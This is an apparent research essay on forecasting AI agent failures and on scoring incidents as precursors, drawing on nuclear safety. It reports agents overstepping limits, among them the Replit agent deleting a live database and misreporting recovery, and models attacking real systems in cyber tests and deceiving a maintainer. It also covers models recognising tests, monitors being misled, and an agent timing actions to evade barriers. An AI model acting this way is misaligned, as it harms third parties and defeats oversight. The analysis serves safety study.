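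Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as in the others. Two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they were poor evidence about long tasks with many tool calls.

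### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A replay of 100,000 conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures by measuring how close a model comes to them.

The forecasting method starts with the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that the model's response to it will show a certain behaviour. If a model complies with a request for dangerous instructions once in 1,000 tries, the elicitation probability is 0.001. A tester who tried the query once would almost certainly see a refusal and learn nothing about how much more likely the model might be to comply with other queries.

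Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is a rough forecast of the worst query among n. Drawing on extreme value theory, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = α + β ln n

where α and β are constants. A graph of the left side against ln n is then a straight line. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

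For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold. Even if the test contained only refusals, the forecast elicitation probability would be 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the one-in-10,000 query and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the one-in-100,000 query.

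To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They estimated the line from a small sample and compared its prediction with the worst query in a larger sample. For speed, they mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

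Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the worst ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

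A model could give the same instructions in other words, so the probability of one sentence differs from the probability of useful help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also tested their forecasts on misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points when none of the instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer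 most needs a forecast. Answers to such questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both samples came from the same pool. Real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and users find new uses for a better model. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts remain after such changes. They suggest building the test from past use or a small trial release, which would help as long as use stayed similar.

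The line also applies to only one model version. It uses results from a little use of that version to predict failures over a lot of use, but retraining could change both its height and its slope. A developer could replay old conversations with each new model, generate many replies to each message, and fit a new line. That would combine the two methods, and the forecast would depend on both how accurate the simulation is and how straight the line is. The largest experiments went up to 500,000 queries, while a popular service handles far more in a day.

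### Models that recognise tests

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could seem harmless during testing but behave differently after release.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people asking for help with schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

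This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, which is different from thinking about being tested unprompted. In tests for scheming, where a model might secretly work against its users, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 27% of its reasoning, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in replayed conversations. A comment on Williams and colleagues' work suggests that the rate was slightly higher in real use than in the replays because tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspicious.

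If a model can often tell when it is being tested, forecasts based on tests could be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 situations it takes to be real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in one test in 10,000. If it also mistakes 5% of real use for a test, it will misbehave in 95 of every 10,000 real tasks, so the tests would underestimate the failure rate 95-fold. Replayed conversations would give nearly the right rate, because the model would suspect a test about as often as in real use.

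Newer models appear to think about tests much more often. In one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure alone doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real use, because it might have wondered about being tested just as often in real work. It also doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test.

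In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated research work inside an AI company to see whether four models would sabotage it. They also examined, separately, whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal state to check whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. It reported that this awareness had shaped a specific choice in 43% of its automated tests of Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. A developer needs to know both to correct a forecast. The forecast failure rate should go up if the model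 behaved better because it suspected a test, and down if it behaved worse.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, without good reason, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. A tester who dismissed these attacks because the model thought they were simulated would have forecast a lower risk of a failure that had already happened outside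 a simulation.

### Failures outside the replayed conversations

Replaying old conversations avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested, but it can reveal only failures that those conversations trigger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. If none of the million contained a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of three per million, 30 times the true rate.

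They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, to find failures more efficiently, and then correcting for the bias. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention a certain topic, and the failure rate within that 1% is one in 100,000. A million replays drawn from those conversations would contain about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the rate for all conversations. But the developer has to guess the right topic. If the failures occur elsewhere, the oversampling will make the model seem safer than it is.

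Even this method can't reveal a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked. If a new model can manage a user's bank account and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few realistic requests to move money and no record of how the bank's systems responded. In the equation, D(h) is close to zero for these situations, so they add almost nothing to the forecast, however high f(h) is. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend other kinds of pre-release tests for such risks. Testers would have to invent those situations themselves, which again makes it easier for the model to recognise the test.

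## From advice to action: how the harm per failure changes

Even an accurate forecast of how often a new model will fail does not show how much harm each failure will do. That depends largely on whether the model is used as an adviser, where someone has to act on its output before anything changes outside the conversation, or autonomously, where the system itself acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that a couple of years earlier, AI models were broadly available only as chatbots that answered questions, but they can now run code, manage files and work across several applications.

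Many products fall between advising and acting. An agent that asks for permission before every step is close to an adviser, but that changes if the user turns off the requests, even though the model stays the same.

### Errors that nobody stops

The expected harm from one use is a product of three quantities:

harm per use = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it × average severity

Severity here refers to the errors that get through. Suppose an adviser errs once in 1,000 uses, and people catch 95% of its errors before acting on them. The agent that replaces it errs once in 10,000 uses, but nobody checks its work. Suppose also that one error in ten would be severe, and that people catch 99% of the adviser's severe errors because these are easier to notice.

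| In a million uses | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors that people catch | 950 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 100 |
| Severe errors that get through | 1 | 10 |

The agent makes a tenth as many errors as the adviser, but twice as many get through. To let through as few as the adviser, it would have to err only once in 20,000 uses. Severe errors also rise from 2% to 10% of those that get through, although no single error does more damage than before. How much severe errors increase depends on the assumption that people catch them more reliably than mild ones. If people caught both equally well, five of the adviser's severe errors would get through, and the agent would only double that number.

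An incident record contains few of the errors that people catch, so it can't show how often a system would fail without those people. The adviser's 50 failures per million uses could come from a system that errs once in 1,000 uses and has users who catch 95% of the errors, or from one that errs once in 20,000 uses and has users who catch none. If the developer turned each system into an agent with nobody checking its output, the first would fail 20 times as often as before, while the second's failure rate would stay the same. To find out which system it has, the developer needs a log that includes the caught errors.

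One use of an agent can also involve many more steps than one use of an adviser. If a task takes 100 actions and each has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 1% of tasks will contain an error. Comparing the agent's error rate per action with an adviser's error rate per answer would make the agent look much safer than it is.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. His project was under a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, according to Fortune (2025), wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it himself.

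A chatbot could have suggested the same deletion, but Lemkin would have had to carry it out himself on a live database during a freeze. The agent already had access, and the freeze did not block it from making changes. Its false statement about recovery was an error of advice, the kind a chatbot could also make. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, a temporary loss would have become permanent.

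The public records overstate what happened. The OECD's automated monitor entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". On the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the entry's title mentions the loss of production data but not its recovery. Anyone who judged severity from this wording would count a reversible failure as irreversible.

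Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate the databases that developers experiment on from live ones, which limits the data a mistake can affect. It would also improve the rollback system, which reduces the damage from mistakes that still happen. It was building a planning-only mode too, which in effect makes the agent an adviser again. According to NDTV, Masad said the tool already had backups that users could restore with one click. If the changes work, the frequency and severity of such deletions before July 2025 are poor guides to what Replit's agent will do afterwards.

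### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The models should not have had internet access, but configuration errors gave it to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had entered the systems of one of three organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January 2026, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

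Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and affected the same company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target. According to the July account, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems installed and ran it. The model then used access from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

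Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time it recognised that the company was real, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Meta confirmed to Osmonbekov that it had a similar case (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests at all three developers, told Sabin that the Gemini cases came from the same security issues as the others, so an analyst should not treat them as independent failures. OpenAI had a case with a different cause, in which its agent found its own way onto the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

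Nobody noticed most of these incidents at the time. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own case on 21 July, and the first two affected organisations it contacted had not detected anything. If OpenAI had not disclosed its case, the public record might still contain none of these incidents.

### Recklessness without concealment

In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also found that they had been reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

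The main evidence came from restarting the models partway through the original runs and changing what they saw. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it was more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that it had no permission, it went ahead much less often.

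A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but it kept going in most of the restarted runs. The harm in the original incident therefore depended partly on luck, which a record of that one run would not show.

The assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. These findings are reassuring about the four incidents, but they don't cover Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 test. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*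 (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer, the person who could have stopped the error. This makes it risky to assume that human checks catch a fixed share of errors regardless of what the model does. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results when they recreated the situation with other companies' models.

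A monitor can miss an incident even when the model conceals nothing. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have flagged the company's three main incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it can't tell how well these figures would carry over to the real world.

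### What makes one mistake expensive

For mistakes that cost money, a rough ceiling on the damage is

loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it × number of copies

Suppose a shop gives an agent a faulty rule for refunds. The agent issues one refund a minute, each for up to $500, and staff check the accounts once a day. The shop could lose $500 × 60 × 24, or $720,000, before anyone notices. If 100 copies of the agent followed the same rule in different shops, their combined losses could reach $72 million. A clerk who got the same faulty rule from a chatbot and handled 40 refunds in a working day would lose the shop at most $20,000.

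An agent's permissions determine how much harm each action can do. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that a misaligned or mistaken agent with no tools for acting can mislead its user but can't do anything itself. By Stein's count, the number of public tool packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse.

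People have less time to intervene when an AI agent acts quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes criminals whose agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents changed their own internet addresses and fixed technical problems without an operator. This was deliberate misuse, but an agent can act just as fast when it makes a mistake.

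Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, as the four runs of Opus 4.7 did. Stein warns that one bad update to a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures in finance or critical infrastructure, though larger cascades among agents remain mostly theoretical.

Safeguards can reduce each part of the calculation. If the shop caps each agent's refunds at $5,000 a day, one agent can't lose more than that in a day, however fast it works. If the shop can recover 90% of wrong payments, the $720,000 loss falls to $72,000. Approval steps raise the chance that someone stops the error before any money leaves. A closed sandbox prevents the agent from reaching the real accounts, but the sandboxes in the 2026 tests were not closed.

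Anthropic also checked which of its product safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters used when Claude Code works without approvals would have blocked two. The tests had run without these filters, so the same models would do such harm less often in ordinary products than the incidents suggest. But if a developer removes a safeguard or a customer finds a way around it, the severity rises again even though the model hasn't changed.

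Incident records usually describe the damage, and sometimes the action that caused it, but not what else the agent could have done with its permissions. If one agent with access to a test folder and another with access to a company's payroll each deleted a single test file, the two entries would look much the same. Even the damage can be unclear. A September 2026 entry on the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise IT systems* page concerns a report to Spain's data protection authority of an intrusion by an AI agent. The authority had not identified the organisation, the AI system, the date of the attack or the number of people affected.

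### How much people let agents do

Two studies from early 2026 measured the shift towards autonomous use directly. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Some only read data or help with analysis, while "action tools" change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The share of downloads that were action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Total downloads grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and February 2026.

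Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download figures, and had to assume that everyone who installed a package used all its tools. The figures may mostly reflect developers trying tools out. Still, the trend was at least as strong among tools from registered companies, where the action share rose from 21% to 71%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's own Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the longest stretches, the top one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more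 ambitious work. If so, the chance that nobody stops an error can rise while the model stays the same.

New users let Claude Code act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for a mistake that builds over several minutes, but a user can't step in fast enough to stop an agent from deleting a database in a second.

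Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million actions by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the results later, or whether some of the riskiest actions were only tests.

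More recent figures suggest that agent use has kept growing. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

### From helping attackers to attacking

Cyberattacks show the same shift. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades each reported attack by how much of it the AI carried out. In all 27 cases from 2024, AI only assisted human attackers. It did some of the attack work itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025, and in 79 of 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Of these 92 attacks, 25 were autonomous and 67 were semi-autonomous.

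At the end of 2024, someone who applied the rule of three to the 27 cases would have concluded that AI did the attack work in at most about 11% of reported attacks. Two years later, the share was 45%. The calculation was correct for 2024, but the process then changed.

The register counts published reports, so part of the increase could come from what people choose to publish. An attack by an autonomous agent is more newsworthy than a phishing email with improved grammar, and security firms may have learned to recognise such attacks. But to explain the whole increase from 2025's 16%, these effects would have to have made attacks by AI about four times as likely to reach the register, relative to attacks in which AI only assisted.

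Anthropic studied people who used AI for cyber operations, without relying on press reports. The share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, in under a year. The rating reflects how dangerous their techniques were rather than how much the AI did unaided, so the increase supports the view that severity is rising but can't confirm the register's figures on autonomy.

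### Using old losses to price new failures

Some estimates of harm per failure from the period when AI only gave advice can still be used once AI acts. When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented court case, the lawyer is rebuked and perhaps fined, and the client is harmed. If an agent files the brief, each invented case will probably do about as much damage, so records of past losses remain useful. Fewer people will catch the error, so an insurer would need a new estimate of how often it happens, and could adjust the harm estimates if agents file in larger lawsuits. The past losses apply only if the agent can do nothing during the task that a person following its advice would not have done.

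No single multiplier can adjust past losses for an agent with wider powers. Multiplying every past loss by five leaves the proportions between them unchanged. In extreme value theory, this changes the location and scale of the distribution but not its shape, ξ. Removing the human check changes the proportions, as when severe errors rose from 2% to 10% of those that got through. And if the old record contains no deleted databases, multiplying its losses can't provide an estimate of how much a deleted database would cost.

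For rare, severe failures, a forecaster should therefore start from what the agent can do rather than from the severity of past failures. The refund calculation, a simple case, uses the agent's spending limit, its speed, the time until someone checks and the number of copies, all of which the company can find out before the first failure. The result is an upper limit on the harm, not a probability. This method is much harder to apply to an agent with general-purpose tools, which let it run any code or browse any website, because nobody can list everything it might do. Stein found that such tools had grown from 41% to 50% of downloads.

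Agents' own failures are the best evidence for the rest of the distribution of harm per failure, if the records separate them from failures of systems that only give advice and note each agent's permissions and safeguards. These records are still short, and they become outdated quickly because companies respond to incidents, as Replit did, by changing what later mistakes can affect.

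## What makes an incident a precursor

No AI agent has yet caused a catastrophe, but some recorded failures may have gone part of the way to one. A precursor is an event that completes part of the causal path to a worse event, and so is evidence of how likely the worse event is. *A Note on Definitions* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) similarly defines precursors as events in the chain that leads to an accident. A precursor is therefore always a precursor of a particular accident, and calling an incident a precursor without naming the accident tells us very little.

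A near miss is a precursor in which almost every step towards an accident happened and one more would have caused it, as on the flight before the first 737 MAX crash. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light at a busy junction without hitting anyone.

Many minor failures are not precursors of anything much worse. Corcoran suggests, from anecdotal experience, that events become about ten times rarer with each step up in severity, and that small and large events generally have the same causes. That is plausible in a nuclear plant, where most of the equipment protects one reactor, but much less plausible for AI incidents, which involve many unrelated harms.

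### Scoring an event by what could have followed

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action, and three barriers could stop it. A permission check fails with probability 0.1, an automated monitor with probability 0.05, and a human reviewer with probability 0.02. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, so one attempt in 10,000 ends in catastrophe.

The score of an attempt is the probability that it would have ended in catastrophe, given the failures that actually happened. The analyst sets the probability to 1 for each barrier that failed and keeps the usual probability for the others, even if they held this time. For 10,000 attempts, the expected results are:

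| What happened | Attempts | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check held | 9,000 | 0.0001 |
| Check failed, monitor held | 950 | 0.001 |
| Check and monitor failed, reviewer held | 49 | 0.02 |
| Everything failed | 1 | 1 |

An attempt that only the reviewer stopped scores 200 times as high as one stopped by the permission check, but a simple count would weight them equally.

These events make it possible to estimate the rate of catastrophe before one happens. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will have happened after 1,000 attempts, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.003, which is 30 times the true probability. But about five attempts will have got past both the check and the monitor. If tests have shown that the reviewer misses 2% of such attempts, the estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.0001. That count will vary, but there is an 86% chance that the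 estimate will be within a factor of two of the true probability.

The analyst has to pick one stage of the path and count the events that reached it. Each row of the table contributes about one expected catastrophe, so adding up all the scores would give a total of nearly four, when the true expected number is one.

### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to score events at nuclear power plants in this way, with severe damage to a reactor's core as the catastrophe. The programme is still running, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* came out in June 2026.

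The programme has much better data than anyone has on AI. The law requires plants to report safety failures, and the NRC has inspectors at every plant. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute". For the first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts examined about 19,400 reports and identified 169 precursors.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the current method. An initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. For events that need a detailed analysis, analysts adjust a risk model of the plant to match what happened, then calculate one of two scores:

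- If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability that core damage would follow, given that disruption and any equipment failures.
- If equipment was out of service but nothing disrupted the plant, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over that period.

In the AI example, suppose an agent attempts the dangerous action once a year on average, and the monitor is off for a month without anyone noticing. The chance of catastrophe in that month is 1/12 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.00017, compared with 0.000008 in a normal month. The lapse's score is the difference, about 0.00016, even if the agent didn't attempt the action that month.

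An event is generally a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, an "important" precursor at one in 10,000, and a "significant" one at one in 1,000. For disruptions, the NRC raises the lowest threshold at some plants to exclude routine shutdowns. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has one of the highest scores, 0.4. An engineer started the fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania has no score because it damaged the core.

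Scores can reveal changes that a count would miss. Analysts found another 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, but these were less serious, and the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 23 to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and added protection, but warns against inferring longer trends from the programme's reports because the selection rules and risk models kept changing.

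### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that, as the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, which let cooling water escape. A gauge misleadingly showed a high water level, and the operators interrupted the emergency cooling. After 20 to 25 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and there were no serious consequences.

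On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators, also worried about a high water level, cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours, and the core was severely damaged.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the NRC, sent Congress a calculation by three of its fellows that compared the two events. They multiplied four numbers:

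- three disruptions to the water supply per reactor-year
- a 0.03 chance that the relief valve would fail to close
- a 0.5 chance that the valve was in use, since plants kept it blocked half the time
- a 0.027 chance that the operators would interrupt the emergency cooling

The product is about 0.0012 per reactor-year. The last barrier was the operators' chance to notice the leak and close the backup valve. The fellows put the probability that the operators would fail at 0.001 for Davis-Besse and 0.125 for Three Mile Island, where the reactor had more leftover heat and the operators had less time. By these figures, the same chain of failures was 125 times as dangerous at Three Mile Island.

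The NRC gives the Davis-Besse event a score of one in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor. Its list contains 15 significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, and 11 of them scored higher. Even if the programme had existed at the time, a ranking by score would not have singled out Davis-Besse. How the operators had misread their instruments was more useful to know than the score, because crews at similar plants could make the same mistake.

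### A precursor that warned too few people

Some people did understand this. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if Davis-Besse had been at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, raised similar concerns. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, but the manufacturer had not told its customers, and nobody sent the plants' operators the right instructions.

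Davis-Besse was therefore a precursor, but it was hardly a warning shot, meaning an event that leads people to take a danger more seriously. The accident at Three Mile Island had that effect. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors, but the programme started only in the summer of 1979, after the accident.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, one person can see a narrow escape where another sees evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Branwen therefore considers it circular to promise to worry about a risk after a warning shot. Whether an event is a precursor, however, does not depend on anyone's reaction. A warning shot also doesn't have to be a precursor. For example, a staged video of a robot attacking someone might frighten legislators into action without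 completing a step towards any real accident.

### What the score takes for granted

A score is meaningful only if analysts know the path from incident to accident, the barriers' failure probabilities are stable, and the risk model includes any connections between barrier failures. A new AI model can undermine each condition.

Even in the nuclear industry, analysts did not always know the path from an incident to an accident. The NRC's first large risk study, published in 1975, did not cover the type of system that sent the false signal at Davis-Besse, and it used the accident sequences of another manufacturer's reactors. When the advisory committee's fellows traced the Davis-Besse event through the study's diagram, they reached an outcome without a core melt. The study did better with broad categories of accidents. The President's Commission concluded from it that an accident like Three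 Mile Island was likely enough for the industry to have expected one by then.

Sattison warns that a risk model may be inadequate if a noteworthy event does not fit it. This remained a problem for years. In 1990, for example, analysts identified 28 precursors but also found 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information.

An AI model with new abilities can create paths to catastrophe that nobody has mapped. Suppose a new model bypasses both the permission check and the monitor in 5% of its attempts. The chance of catastrophe per attempt then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, even though every barrier still stops the same share of the attempts that reach it.

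New abilities can also change the failure probabilities. The human reviewer's failure probability of 0.02 came from tests with the old model. If the new model writes explanations so convincing that the reviewer misses 20% of its attempts, an event that only the reviewer stopped should score 0.2 instead of 0.02. Analysts could rescore old incidents for the new model, but only if the records include which barriers failed.

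Connections between failures can matter even more. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that the French utility Électricité de France had put the probability of the Three Mile Island accident at about three in 10 million. When the utility linked the events through operator errors, its estimate was as high as six in 1,000, which is 20,000 times the first figure. In the AI example, if one trick defeats all three barriers in 1% of attempts, catastrophe is about 100 times as likely as first calculated.

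An agent that works against the barriers could create such a connection itself. Suppose the three barriers are down at random for 10%, 5% and 2% of all minutes. All three will be down together in one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. An agent that acted at random times would usually be caught, leaving a trail of partial failures. If it could see the state of the barriers, it could wait until all three were down and succeed within about a week on average, without leaving such a trail. The nuclear programme offers little guidance on attackers who time their actions this way, because it does not evaluate security-related reports.

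### Three hard cases

A chatbot's false legal citation is a precursor of a wrongful court ruling. The lawyer, the opposing side and the judge can each catch the error, and if only the judge does, it is a near miss. But a false citation doesn't complete any step towards a biological attack or an AI seizing power. A model that invents cases might also invent the results of a safety check, which is a reason to test it for false reports, but the citation doesn't provide a score for any catastrophe.

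**A model that misbehaves in a contrived test.** The NRC scores some failures that happen during tests. In December 1977, a test at Davis-Besse found both emergency water pumps inoperable. The NRC scored the event 0.03, about 30 times the score for the stuck valve in September. The plant would have depended on those pumps in an emergency, so the test had found a real gap in its protection.

A failed AI test can count in the same way if the model is already in service and the situation could arise in real use. The score depends on how often the situation arises and what other barriers remain. If it never arises, the score is zero, however alarming the model's behaviour. A test of an unreleased model, or of one that researchers trained to misbehave, is a laboratory demonstration. It can help estimate how often a barrier would fail, but it is not itself a step towards an accident. In the 2026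 cybersecurity tests, the models entered real companies' systems, so those incidents were precursors of more damaging break-ins, regardless of how the models interpreted their surroundings.

When an agent exceeds its permissions to finish a task, the incident is a precursor of a worse accident of the same kind. Replit's agent deleted a live database, and the loss would have been permanent if the data had not been recoverable.

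When an agent ignores permissions to finish its task, whether the incident is also a precursor of an AI seizing power depends on how the seizure would happen. It is an early step if the danger is an agent that pursues its assigned task ever more recklessly and takes whatever resources would help. If the danger is an agent with hostile goals of its own, the first step is having those goals, and an agent that was only trying to finish its task has not taken it. The incident is still evidence about the controls, because controls that fail to stop a careless agent are unlikely to stop a hostile one. A hostile agent may also get past controls that do stop a careless one.

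Nobody can credibly estimate the probability that an incident such as an AI agent ignoring its permissions would lead to a takeover, because nobody has established what the remaining barriers are or how often they would fail. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called even the probability of a past reactor event "ill-defined", since it depends on which other sequences the analyst groups with it. An analyst can record which controls failed and what stopped the agent, but a single number for the chance of a takeover would rest almost entirely on judgment.

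## The argument that catastrophic failures by AI agents would have no precursors

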